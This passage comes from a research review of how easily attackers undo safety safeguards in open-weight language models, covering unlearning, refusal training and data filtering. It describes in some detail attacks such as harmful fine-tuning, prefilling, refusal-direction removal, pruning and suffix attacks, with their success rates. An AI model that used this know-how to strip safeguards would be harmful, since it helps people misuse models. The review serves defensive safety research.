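RR looks almost perfect if the attacker can change only the input, since its accuracy rises only from 26% to 28%. Tampering raises it to 66%, close to the original model's score. TAR is the only method that keeps most of its protection under both kinds of attack, but it scores 1.2 on MT-Bench, so it can barely hold a conversation. Che and colleagues call its robustness to fine-tuning "unremarkable" for this reason. They also trained their own TAR models against simulated attacks of only 16 steps, a quarter of the length Tamirisa and colleagues used, though the published model is among the 65.

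To choose each method's best checkpoint, they combined knowledge loss and general damage in an unlearning score. If $B$ is accuracy on the biosecurity questions and $U$ is an average of three general tests, with MT-Bench counting for half, then for an original model $M$ and an altered model $M'$

$$S=\frac{[B(M)-B(M')]-[U(M)-U(M')]}{B(M)-0.25}$$

A score of 1 means the model now does no better than guessing on biosecurity and has lost nothing else. RR gets $(0.44-0.01)/0.45=0.96$ and TAR gets $(0.42-0.38)/0.45=0.09$.

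Undoing the other methods took very little training. A single update on 64 passages of biology papers from the non-hazardous part of the dataset raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Che and colleagues report that all their fine-tuning attacks took 16 steps or fewer, although their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps.

### The low-dimensional robustness finding

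Che and colleagues then looked at whether the same models were vulnerable to the same attacks. They made a grid of 65 models by 11 attacks, in which each entry was the rise in biosecurity accuracy that the attack produced. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of attacks along which the models differ most. Three combinations explained 89% of the variation. They conclude that robustness lies in a "low-dimensional" space and that different attacks probably exploit related mechanisms.

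The analysis doesn't support the idea that a model that resists one attack better will resist them all better. If robustness did have only one dimension, there would be little need to distinguish the three senses of depth. The first component separates the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks from the other nine, so the input attacks largely miss the largest difference among the models.

The 89% figure is also less surprising than it seems. The success rates of the five input attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, so together they add little more than one dimension. The analysis also centred the columns but apparently didn't rescale them. If so, the attacks with the largest effects, mainly adversarial fine-tuning, would dominate the first component regardless of the mechanisms.

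Che and colleagues weight each model in proportion to its unlearning score, which keeps broken models from distorting the result. But this gives RR's best checkpoint more than ten times the weight of any TAR model. Because TAR was the only method that substantially resisted tampering, the finding mostly describes how models vary among those that did not substantially resist it.

### Which tampering attacks predict input attacks

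Some tampering results predict how well input attacks work. The paper plots the correlations, and *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the paper by the consultancy OwnYourAI, lists them. The last column is the share of comparisons in which tampering recovered more knowledge than the input attack.

| Tampering attack | Correlation with the best input attack | Beat the input attack |
|---|---|---|
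| Embedding perturbation | 0.58 | 54% |
| Activation perturbation | 0.66 | 72% |
| Pruning | 0.87 | 20% |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia | 0.84 | 51% |
| Better of the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks | −0.16 | 98% |

These figures are second-hand but consistent with the paper, which reports positive correlations for the first four attacks. It also reports that adversarial fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of 65 models.

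Pruning best predicts how well a model resists prompts, even though it is the weakest attack. The strongest attack, adversarial fine-tuning, doesn't predict this at all, probably because it restores most of the knowledge in nearly every model, regardless of how well the model resists prompts. It can therefore give a cautious upper estimate of what a prompt might recover, but it can't show which of two models is safer against prompts.

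The UK government's AI Security Institute supplied a confidential input attack as a harder test. The correlations were weaker, but the results of pruning and of fine-tuning on Wikipedia still predicted the attack's success, and adversarial fine-tuning was at least as effective as the institute's attack on 60 of the 65 models. Tampering results also improved predictions of a model's worst result under input attacks, but didn't consistently improve predictions of its average result. For the worst result, they raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83 when the prediction used four attacks. When the institute's biology test replaced WMDP, most of the tampering results added little to what a model's WMDP score already predicted.

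The pruning attack removes the 15% of weights that matter least to the model's activations, whereas Wei and colleagues measured weight locality by removing the few that matter most to refusal. The strong correlation for pruning therefore doesn't show a link between weight locality and resistance to prompts. None of the 11 attacks removed a refusal direction or prefilled a harmful reply. The study tests removability thoroughly but has no direct measure of weight locality or token depth.

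Casper (2025) goes further in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, arguing that fine-tuning brings out a harmful ability at least as well as any other known attack. He concludes that resistance to a small amount of fine-tuning could support a case that a model is safe against other attacks too. If so, an intervention that makes a model more resistant to fine-tuning should, almost by definition, make it more resistant to other attacks.

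The argument holds only if fine-tuning remains the strongest attack on a model trained specifically to resist it. In Kuo and colleagues' tests, abliteration succeeded against the TAR model more often than fine-tuning did. This is a possible counterexample, but a weak one, because most of the fine-tuning data was harmless and a stronger fine-tuning run might have done better than abliteration.

### Why correlation across models isn't transfer

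Transfer means that an intervention aimed at one attack also changes scores on another. A correlation across 65 models shows only whether models that score high on one attack tend to score high on another, and it can have the opposite sign from the intervention's effect.

Suppose researchers train a model with method A or method B and save three checkpoints of each. These invented figures are attack success rates.

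| Length of training | A, input attack | A, tampering | B, input attack | B, tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Long | 20% | 70% | 30% | 40% |

Within each method, every extra stage of training lowers the input attack's success rate by 20 points and tampering's by 10, so the correlation between the two success rates is exactly 1. Across all six models, it is 0.2. Both correlations are positive, but switching from A to B at any stage raises the input attack's success rate by 10 points and lowers tampering's by 30, a trade-off that the correlations don't show.

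A higher pooled correlation wouldn't rule this out. If the checkpoints were twice as far apart, A would give (80, 100), (40, 80) and (0, 60) and B would give (90, 70), (50, 50) and (10, 30), with the input attack first in each pair. The pooled correlation would rise to 0.63, between the values for the embedding and activation attacks above, but switching from A to B would have the same effects as before.

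The 65 models have the same structure as this example, because 64 of them are checkpoints from eight training runs. The study's measure of success is another reason for their scores to move together. An early checkpoint that still answers nearly 70% of the questions correctly has little lost knowledge for any attack to recover, while a late one has up to 45 points to regain. The weighting reduces the influence of the earliest checkpoints but doesn't remove it. Che and colleagues note that their data points aren't independent and don't use the correlations for formal significance tests.

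The table of best checkpoints is better evidence about transfer because it compares each method with the same starting model. With all eight methods, the best input attack could recover at least 72% less, but only TAR reduced what tampering could recover by more than 30%. The rank correlation between the two reductions is about −0.2. Eight methods are too few to distinguish that from zero, but the methods that did better against input attacks showed no tendency to do better against tampering.

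### Nine models tested for refusal

Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on refusal with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and eight versions of it that other developers had already made. Two versions had extra refusal training. Four others were trained with one method each: RR, TAR, latent adversarial training, or DeRTa, which teaches a model to switch to refusing at many points in a harmful reply. Another was a refusal-trained control for the latent adversarial model, and the last was built to comply with any request.

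Every refusal-trained model failed under tampering. The fine-tuning attacks used 16 or 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests and at most 16 steps. The best fine-tuning attack was more effective than any of the five input attacks on all eight of these models, though not on the uncensored model. Cascade, a commercial multi-turn attack from Haize Labs, was also very effective. These results show that neither DeRTa's training on late tokens nor RR's rerouting was enough to stop a short fine-tuning attack. They don't show that the methods made no difference, which would require comparing each model's result with the original model's after the same number of steps.

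Three principal components explained 96% of the variation this time, but that means less with only nine models, which can differ in at most eight independent ways once the average is subtracted. The uncensored model alone may also have created some of the shared variation, because it already complied with most requests and no attack could raise its score by much.

The correlations from the larger study didn't clearly reappear. Che and colleagues found no reliable relation between a model's vulnerability to tampering and its vulnerability to the five input attacks, which they attributed to having only nine models. Tampering results did correlate with Cascade's, but that result is also uncertain because of the small sample.

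### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies adversarial training, an old idea from computer vision, to a model's activations. In ordinary adversarial training, an algorithm searches for inputs that make the model fail, and the model then trains on them. In LAT, the algorithm perturbs the activations instead, and the model trains to behave safely despite the perturbation. This may prepare it for attacks that nobody has thought of, as long as those attacks disturb the activations in a similar way.

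LAT could plausibly help with all three measures of depth, though it targets none in particular. It trains the model under disturbed activations, and a harmful prefill, a removed direction and a fine-tuned weight all alter the activations that later layers receive. This makes LAT a test of whether a general kind of robustness exists.

In the unlearning study, Che and colleagues trained RMU with and without LAT using nearly the same settings, so the comparison is fairly clean. With LAT, accuracy on the biosecurity questions was higher before any attack (32% compared with 26%), under the best input attack (39% compared with 34%) and under the best tampering attack (64% compared with 57%). The attacks raised accuracy by almost the same amount with and without LAT, so LAT seems to have weakened the unlearning slightly without making it more robust. However, this is one pair of training runs,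 and the figures come from the checkpoint with the best unlearning score in each run. Selecting on that score may have favoured a different balance between knowledge loss and usefulness in each run.

Casper, who worked on LAT for several years, similarly says that overall the method improved the results but didn't solve the problem as he had hoped it would.

### TamperBench

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made the attacks much stronger by adapting them to each model. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Six of the nine attacks fine-tuned the model on harmful examples, two fine-tuned it on harmless books, and one optimised the input embeddings. They ran each fine-tuning attack 40 times on each model, varying the learning rate, number of steps and other settings. They kept the trial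 that produced the most harmful replies without lowering accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test, by more than a tenth.

The limit on lost accuracy matters because some of the most compliant models were no longer useful. Without the limit, the search selected a version of Qwen3-8B whose MMLU-Pro accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%.

Replies were scored with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its harmful answer was. For each of the 21 models, the most effective attack produced a score above 0.74. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 over the malicious attacks and refused 10% of requests after them, the same share as the base version of Llama-3-8B. Judged by refusal rate, fine-tuning had removed whatever refusal the instruction-tuned model had gained in training.

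The five defences had different aims. RR and LAT were introduced earlier. CRL is meant to resist attacks through prompts and embeddings, and it extends circuit breaking by training the model to group together its activations on harmful prompts. ReFAT simulates the removal of the refusal direction during training, much as DeepRefusal does, so it targets weight locality. Only TAR was designed to resist fine-tuning.

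After malicious tampering, the TAR model refused 38% of requests, while the other four refused between 9% and 13%. TAR also lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. However, its MMLU-Pro accuracy before any attack was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, but TAR's accuracy was still only 24% with a judge that allowed for the format.

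The ReFAT result suggests that training a model to keep refusing when its refusal direction is removed doesn't make refusal harder to remove by fine-tuning. This agrees with what Kuo and colleagues found for their own abliteration-resistant training. But Hossain and colleagues didn't remove the refusal direction from these models, so their experiment doesn't confirm that their version of ReFAT made the models resist that attack.

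The comparison is more complete for CRL, which was tested against both suffix attacks and malicious tampering. To check their own implementation, Hossain and colleagues attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with optimised suffixes, and CRL lowered the success rate from 15% to 5%. When they applied CRL to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the average score after malicious tampering was within 0.04 of the undefended models'. CRL therefore cut the success rate of suffix attacks by two thirds but barely changed how easily tampering could remove the models' safeguards, though the two tests used slightly different Llama models.

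### Whether the ranking holds across attacks

TAR ranks first among the defended models, but its lead depends on the model and the judge. Hossain and colleagues reimplemented seven defences and applied each to three models with its developers' recommended settings. Their version of TAR lowered the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the base Llama-3-8B or on Qwen3-8B. For the published TAR model, a different StrongREJECT judge gave an average of 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. This difference makes the defence look considerably stronger than the fall in the worst score does.

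The ranking of the defences below TAR depends on the kind of attack. After fine-tuning on harmless text, the published CRL model had an average score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model, but after malicious attacks both averaged 0.85. CRL therefore helps against accidental damage but offers no measurable protection from someone who intends to remove the safeguard.

The ranking of the defences also changes with the strength of the attack. Booster, which trains a model so that one step of harmful fine-tuning has little effect, was among the defences that made almost no difference in the main comparison. Hossain and colleagues then tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data, and tuned Booster's settings against it. This version lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama-3-8B base model. Against the full-strength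 attack, no version of Booster or TAR in this experiment brought the score below 0.82.

In the full search, "removability" means whether an attacker can eventually undo a safeguard, because the search includes attacks of up to 1,024 steps and keeps the best of 40 trials. It can't distinguish a safeguard that fails after five steps from one that fails after 500, so a defence could make removal noticeably slower and still look worthless in TamperBench's main results. Tests with the weaker attack can reveal such a difference, and the defences do better in them, but they had an advantage because they had been tuned against that same attack.

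Low scores can also reflect low ability. After malicious tampering, the Qwen3 base models with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters refused about equally often, but the smaller model averaged 0.76 and the larger 0.84 because the smaller model's harmful answers were less specific and less convincing. Low ability could also explain part of TAR's lower score, but not its higher refusal rate.

Larger models were no harder to tamper with than smaller ones in a smaller set of runs. After LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and the 8B version 0.83, while Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Qwen3-8B 0.81. After a jailbreak-tuning attack, which adds a fixed framing to the harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Qwen3-8B 0.89. Hossain and colleagues tested these models without added defences, so a method such as TAR might still do less general damage to a larger model.

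## Why a gain on one measure may not carry over

In the comparisons so far, interventions mostly improved the measure they were designed for and helped the others much less. Two small invented models show how this can happen.

### Two models that separate the measures

Let $x_t$ be a model's activation just before it writes token $t$ of a reply. The *one-direction model* refuses at any position where

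$$\hat r^{\top}x_t>1$$

and otherwise continues the text. Suppose $\hat r^{\top}x_t$ is 2 whenever the request is harmful and 0 whenever it is harmless. The *first-token model* instead reads 1,000 directions, all at right angles to one another, each with the same values of 2 and 0. It refuses if at least one of them satisfies

$$t=1\quad\text{and}\quad\hat r_i^{\top}x_t>1$$

Each of the 1,000 checks has its own test of whether $t=1$, so no single component can switch them all off.

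| Test on a harmful request | One-direction model | First-token model |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Refuses | Refuses |
| 40 harmful tokens prefilled | Refuses | Complies |
| One direction removed | Complies | Refuses |

Both models get a perfect score on an ordinary benchmark. The one-direction model has unlimited token depth, but one edit disables its refusals. The first-token model keeps refusing until it has lost all 1,000 directions, but a single prefilled token bypasses its refusals.

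How easily fine-tuning removes a safeguard can change without affecting the safeguard's resistance to prefilling or to removing directions, because those two attacks involve no gradient steps. Suppose a developer stores a weight $w$ as $0.01u$ and lets fine-tuning adjust $u$. The model computes exactly what it did before, so its scores on the other two measures stay the same. But the gradient for $u$ is a hundredth of the gradient for $w$, and a change in $u$ moves $w$ by only a hundredth as much, so one step of plain gradient descent moves $w$ 10,000 times less. An attacker who noticed could compute $w$ and train it directly, so slow fine-tuning doesn't prove that a safeguard is deep in any other sense.

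These models show only that transfer isn't guaranteed. The way real models learn could still link the measures.

### Fine-tuning through the first tokens

Qi and colleagues argue that low token depth makes refusal easy to remove. If so, the two measures are linked, because fine-tuning does its damage mainly through the first few tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a theorem about why training concentrates on those tokens.

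Their main assumption, autoregressive consistency, is that a base model assigns nearly all probability to the actual next token once a reply is under way. For any small $\epsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ after which the model gives each actual next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$. They assume this for the refusals in the safety data and, with DPO, for the harmful replies too.

The argument starts from how a model turns scores, called logits, into probabilities. Let $p$ be the list of next-token probabilities at a late position and $p_y$ the probability of the actual next token. The matrix $A=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$ describes how a small change in the logits alters the probabilities, and its overall size is limited by

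$$\lVert A\rVert_F^2\le 1-p_y^2<2\epsilon$$

When the model is nearly certain, changing the logits slightly has little effect. If $C$ limits how strongly the logits respond to the weights, the gradient of the ordinary training loss at that token is at most

$$\frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}$$

For $\epsilon=0.01$, this is about $0.14C$. Late tokens therefore contribute little to the update, and the early tokens dominate it.

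To extend this to many updates, Lyu and colleagues also assume limits on the curvature of the predictions and on the size of the loss gradient. They require a learning rate small enough to keep the total movement of the weights within a fixed limit. Under these conditions, the model's late predictions stay within a chosen distance of the base model's throughout training. This is partly because weights that hardly move can't change any prediction much. The theorem also shows that late predictions move less than early ones for the same movement of the weights.

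Real models satisfy the main assumption only loosely. When Lyu and colleagues measured Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening of a reply but levelled off at around 0.5, which they describe as support for a "soft" version of the assumption. At $\epsilon=0.5$ the theorem's limit on $A$ is 1, which holds for any set of probabilities, so the theorem is uninformative here. The loss gradient with respect to the logits gives a better idea of the effect. Its length is between $1-p_y$ and $1.41(1-p_y)$, so a token with a probability of 0.5 contributes roughly half as much as one with a probability near zero. Late tokens in a refusal should therefore give a weaker but not negligible training signal.

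*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming the model is nearly certain. When training penalises the expected harm of a whole reply, the gradient at each position depends on how much the token chosen there still affects that expected harm. Once the earlier tokens have settled whether the reply is harmful, the gradient at later positions is exactly zero.

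Both results are about safety training, and Lyu and colleagues don't fine-tune any model on harmful data, so applying their theorem to a harmful fine-tuning attack is an inference. An ordinary aligned model already assigns fairly high probability to the later tokens of a harmful answer, so the attack should mostly change the opening. Protecting the opening should therefore block much of the attack, as Qi and colleagues found when they constrained the first five tokens.

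Recovery training gives the attack more to undo, but it also makes harmful text less likely late in an answer, so fine-tuning on a harmful answer produces larger gradients there. This is consistent with the recovery-trained Llama-2's modest gain in resistance to harmful examples. Recovery training hardly reduced the success of the backdoor attack, though, even though that attack also trained on complete harmful answers, and a shared route doesn't predict this result.

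Weight locality doesn't seem to share such a route with removability, since freezing the safety-critical weights hardly protected refusal in Wei and colleagues' tests.

### Suppressed knowledge and missing knowledge

A different explanation is that most safeguards leave the harmful knowledge in place and only block access to it, so different attacks can bypass the block in different ways. RR's failure after fine-tuning and SEAM's failure under abliteration both fit this explanation. Kuo and colleagues conclude from their attacks that robust safeguards for open-weight models will have to eliminate harmful knowledge instead of relying on refusal.

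A model that never learned something should be safer on all three measures, because a prefill, an edit or a little fine-tuning can't bring out knowledge the model doesn't have. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested part of this prediction by filtering the pretraining data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their simplest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which removed about 8% of the main training documents. A more selective version used a trained classifier to decide which of the flagged documents to drop. Even when they used the classifier throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

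Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the public WMDP biology questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. To measure ignorance more accurately, O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second test, they hid the list of choices and compared the probability the model assigned to each answer.

| Training data | Multiple choice | Choices hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
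|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Word list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Word list, with the classifier in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models scored close to chance when the answer choices were hidden. On multiple choice, they kept around half of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance, which could reflect remaining knowledge or better guessing.

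O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the biology papers that come with WMDP. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards withstood. Those safeguards were circuit breakers, with and without latent adversarial training. The paper left out TAR because it takes a lot of compute and damages fluency. The step count is slightly rounded up, since 305 million tokens at the stated batch size come to about 9,300 steps.

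The difference between the two kinds of safeguard is clearer after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid the circuit breakers but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The suppression account predicts this result, because such text can disrupt a block on what a model knows but can't teach the filtered models the biology they never learned.

Filtering leaves a model able to use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put the abstract of a relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breakers largely prevented this, because they disrupt the processing of hazardous text wherever it comes from. The combination also did better than filtering alone against prompts with worked examples and against optimised changes to the activations. But no model withstood fine-tuning followed by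 questions with the abstract supplied, because the circuit breakers were the only protection against supplied text and fine-tuning could remove them.

Filtering training data can leave a model without certain knowledge, but there may be no equivalent way to make refusal durable. O'Brien and colleagues also tested another group's models, which were trained on data with toxic and otherwise harmful text filtered out. These models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suggest that facts come from a small part of the training data, while a tendency such as complying with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge and can emerge from the rest. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, the results of filtering out knowledge are a poor guide to how durable refusal could become.

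Models can also relearn missing knowledge. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, though larger models needed more computation. O'Brien and colleagues similarly acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a large amount, as their attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs. They expect obtaining the data to be harder, since WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

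*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that changing the parameterisation of O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model, much like storing $w$ as $0.01u$, easily reproduces the filtered model's resistance. Since the unfiltered model still has the knowledge, slow fine-tuning evidently doesn't prove that a model lacks it. The paper concludes that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own. This conclusion would follow more directly if an attacker could also speed up relearning in the filtered model by changing its parameterisation.

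The suppression account also doesn't easily explain a result that Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report in *DETER*. They filtered medical text from the training data and, during pretraining, added updates that made the model worse at predicting such text. At 1 billion parameters, this model needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a model trained with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model's performance on medical papers. If resistance to relearning depended only on how much knowledge was left, the added updates shouldn't have increased it so much in a model that had hardly any medical knowledge. Resistance must also depend on how easily the weights can move towards the missing knowledge, which neither prefilling nor abliteration measures.

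### Defences fitted to particular attacks

A simpler explanation is that a defence works mainly against attacks like those used in its training. TAR, for example, is weak against unfamiliar fine-tuning runs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that each method of this kind trains against a narrow class of tampering, and that the best resistance outside testers have confirmed lasts only several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

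The same narrowness appears among measures of token depth. Besides ordinary prefilling, Lyu and colleagues tested an insertion attack, which places a short piece of harmful text partway through a refusal. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Qi and colleagues' 256 harmful instructions in three ways and measured attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI.

| Training | Prefill, 25 tokens | Prefill, 100 tokens | Insertion, 25 tokens | Insertion, 100 tokens |
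|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from prefills | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from insertions | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Lyu and colleagues say that training on prefills transfers poorly to insertions. This slightly understates the transfer, because training on prefills still reduced the success rate of insertion attacks by 60% to 76% relative to plain refusals. But training on insertions did much better against insertions and about as well against prefills at 100 tokens. A prefill is an insertion placed before any of the refusal, so training on insertions also covered prefills. These figures count an attack as successful if no refusal phrase appears in the next 50 tokens.

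The plain-refusal model is also the control that Qi and colleagues' original study lacked. Its results show that extra refusal training on the same instructions doesn't produce resistance to prefilling.

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) offers a test of whether a defence can avoid this narrowness by changing more of the model. The paper uses "depth" to mean how far a defence extends through a model's layers. Its method, RepNoise, changed the layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat more evenly than a comparison method, which raised the loss on harmful answers but didn't push activations towards noise, and which mostly changed the last layers. After fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples at the lowest learning rate tested, the comparison model scored 0.70 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, and the RepNoise model scored 0.12.

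To test whether this reach mattered, they repeated the RepNoise training with different groups of the 32 layers frozen, then attacked each model at two learning rates.

| Layers frozen during RepNoise training | Rate 0.00003, 1,000 examples | Rate 0.00003, 10,000 examples | Rate 0.00006, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Last layer | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
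| 20 to 31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The table shows that which layers the defence changed mattered more than how many. Freezing the top 12 layers made almost no difference, while freezing the bottom 11 removed the protection completely. This finding is narrower than Rosati and colleagues' conclusion that an effective defence needs depth. The results are also inconsistent in one place, since freezing only the last layer gave 0.67 in the longer attack, but freezing that layer along with the 11 below it gave 0.13. Variation between runs could explain this, and RepNoise is sensitive to its settings.

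RepNoise's protection did extend to some unfamiliar harms. When Rosati and colleagues left categories such as violent content out of the defence's training and then attacked the model with them, its harmfulness score never rose above 0.14. But the attack data came from BeaverTails, the same dataset used to train the defence. RepNoise could fail when the attack used harmful questions from HEx-PHI instead, and a defence trained on harmful questions didn't protect against training on toxic text. A model's depth in layers is the same whichever dataset the attacker picks, so it can't by itself predict how long the safeguard will last.

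An explanation based on familiar attacks predicts these failures and DeepRefusal's results, where each part of the training fixed only its own weakness, but not how widely some defences work. RR used no attacks in training and still lowered the success of prefills, optimised suffixes and steering. Training on insertions also lowered the success of optimised suffixes against Llama-2-7B-Chat from 34.5% to 2.5%, although some of that gain may come from additional refusal training. These attacks all have to get the model to write harmful text without changing its weights, so a defence that interrupts such text can stop several of them. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can also change the interruption itself.
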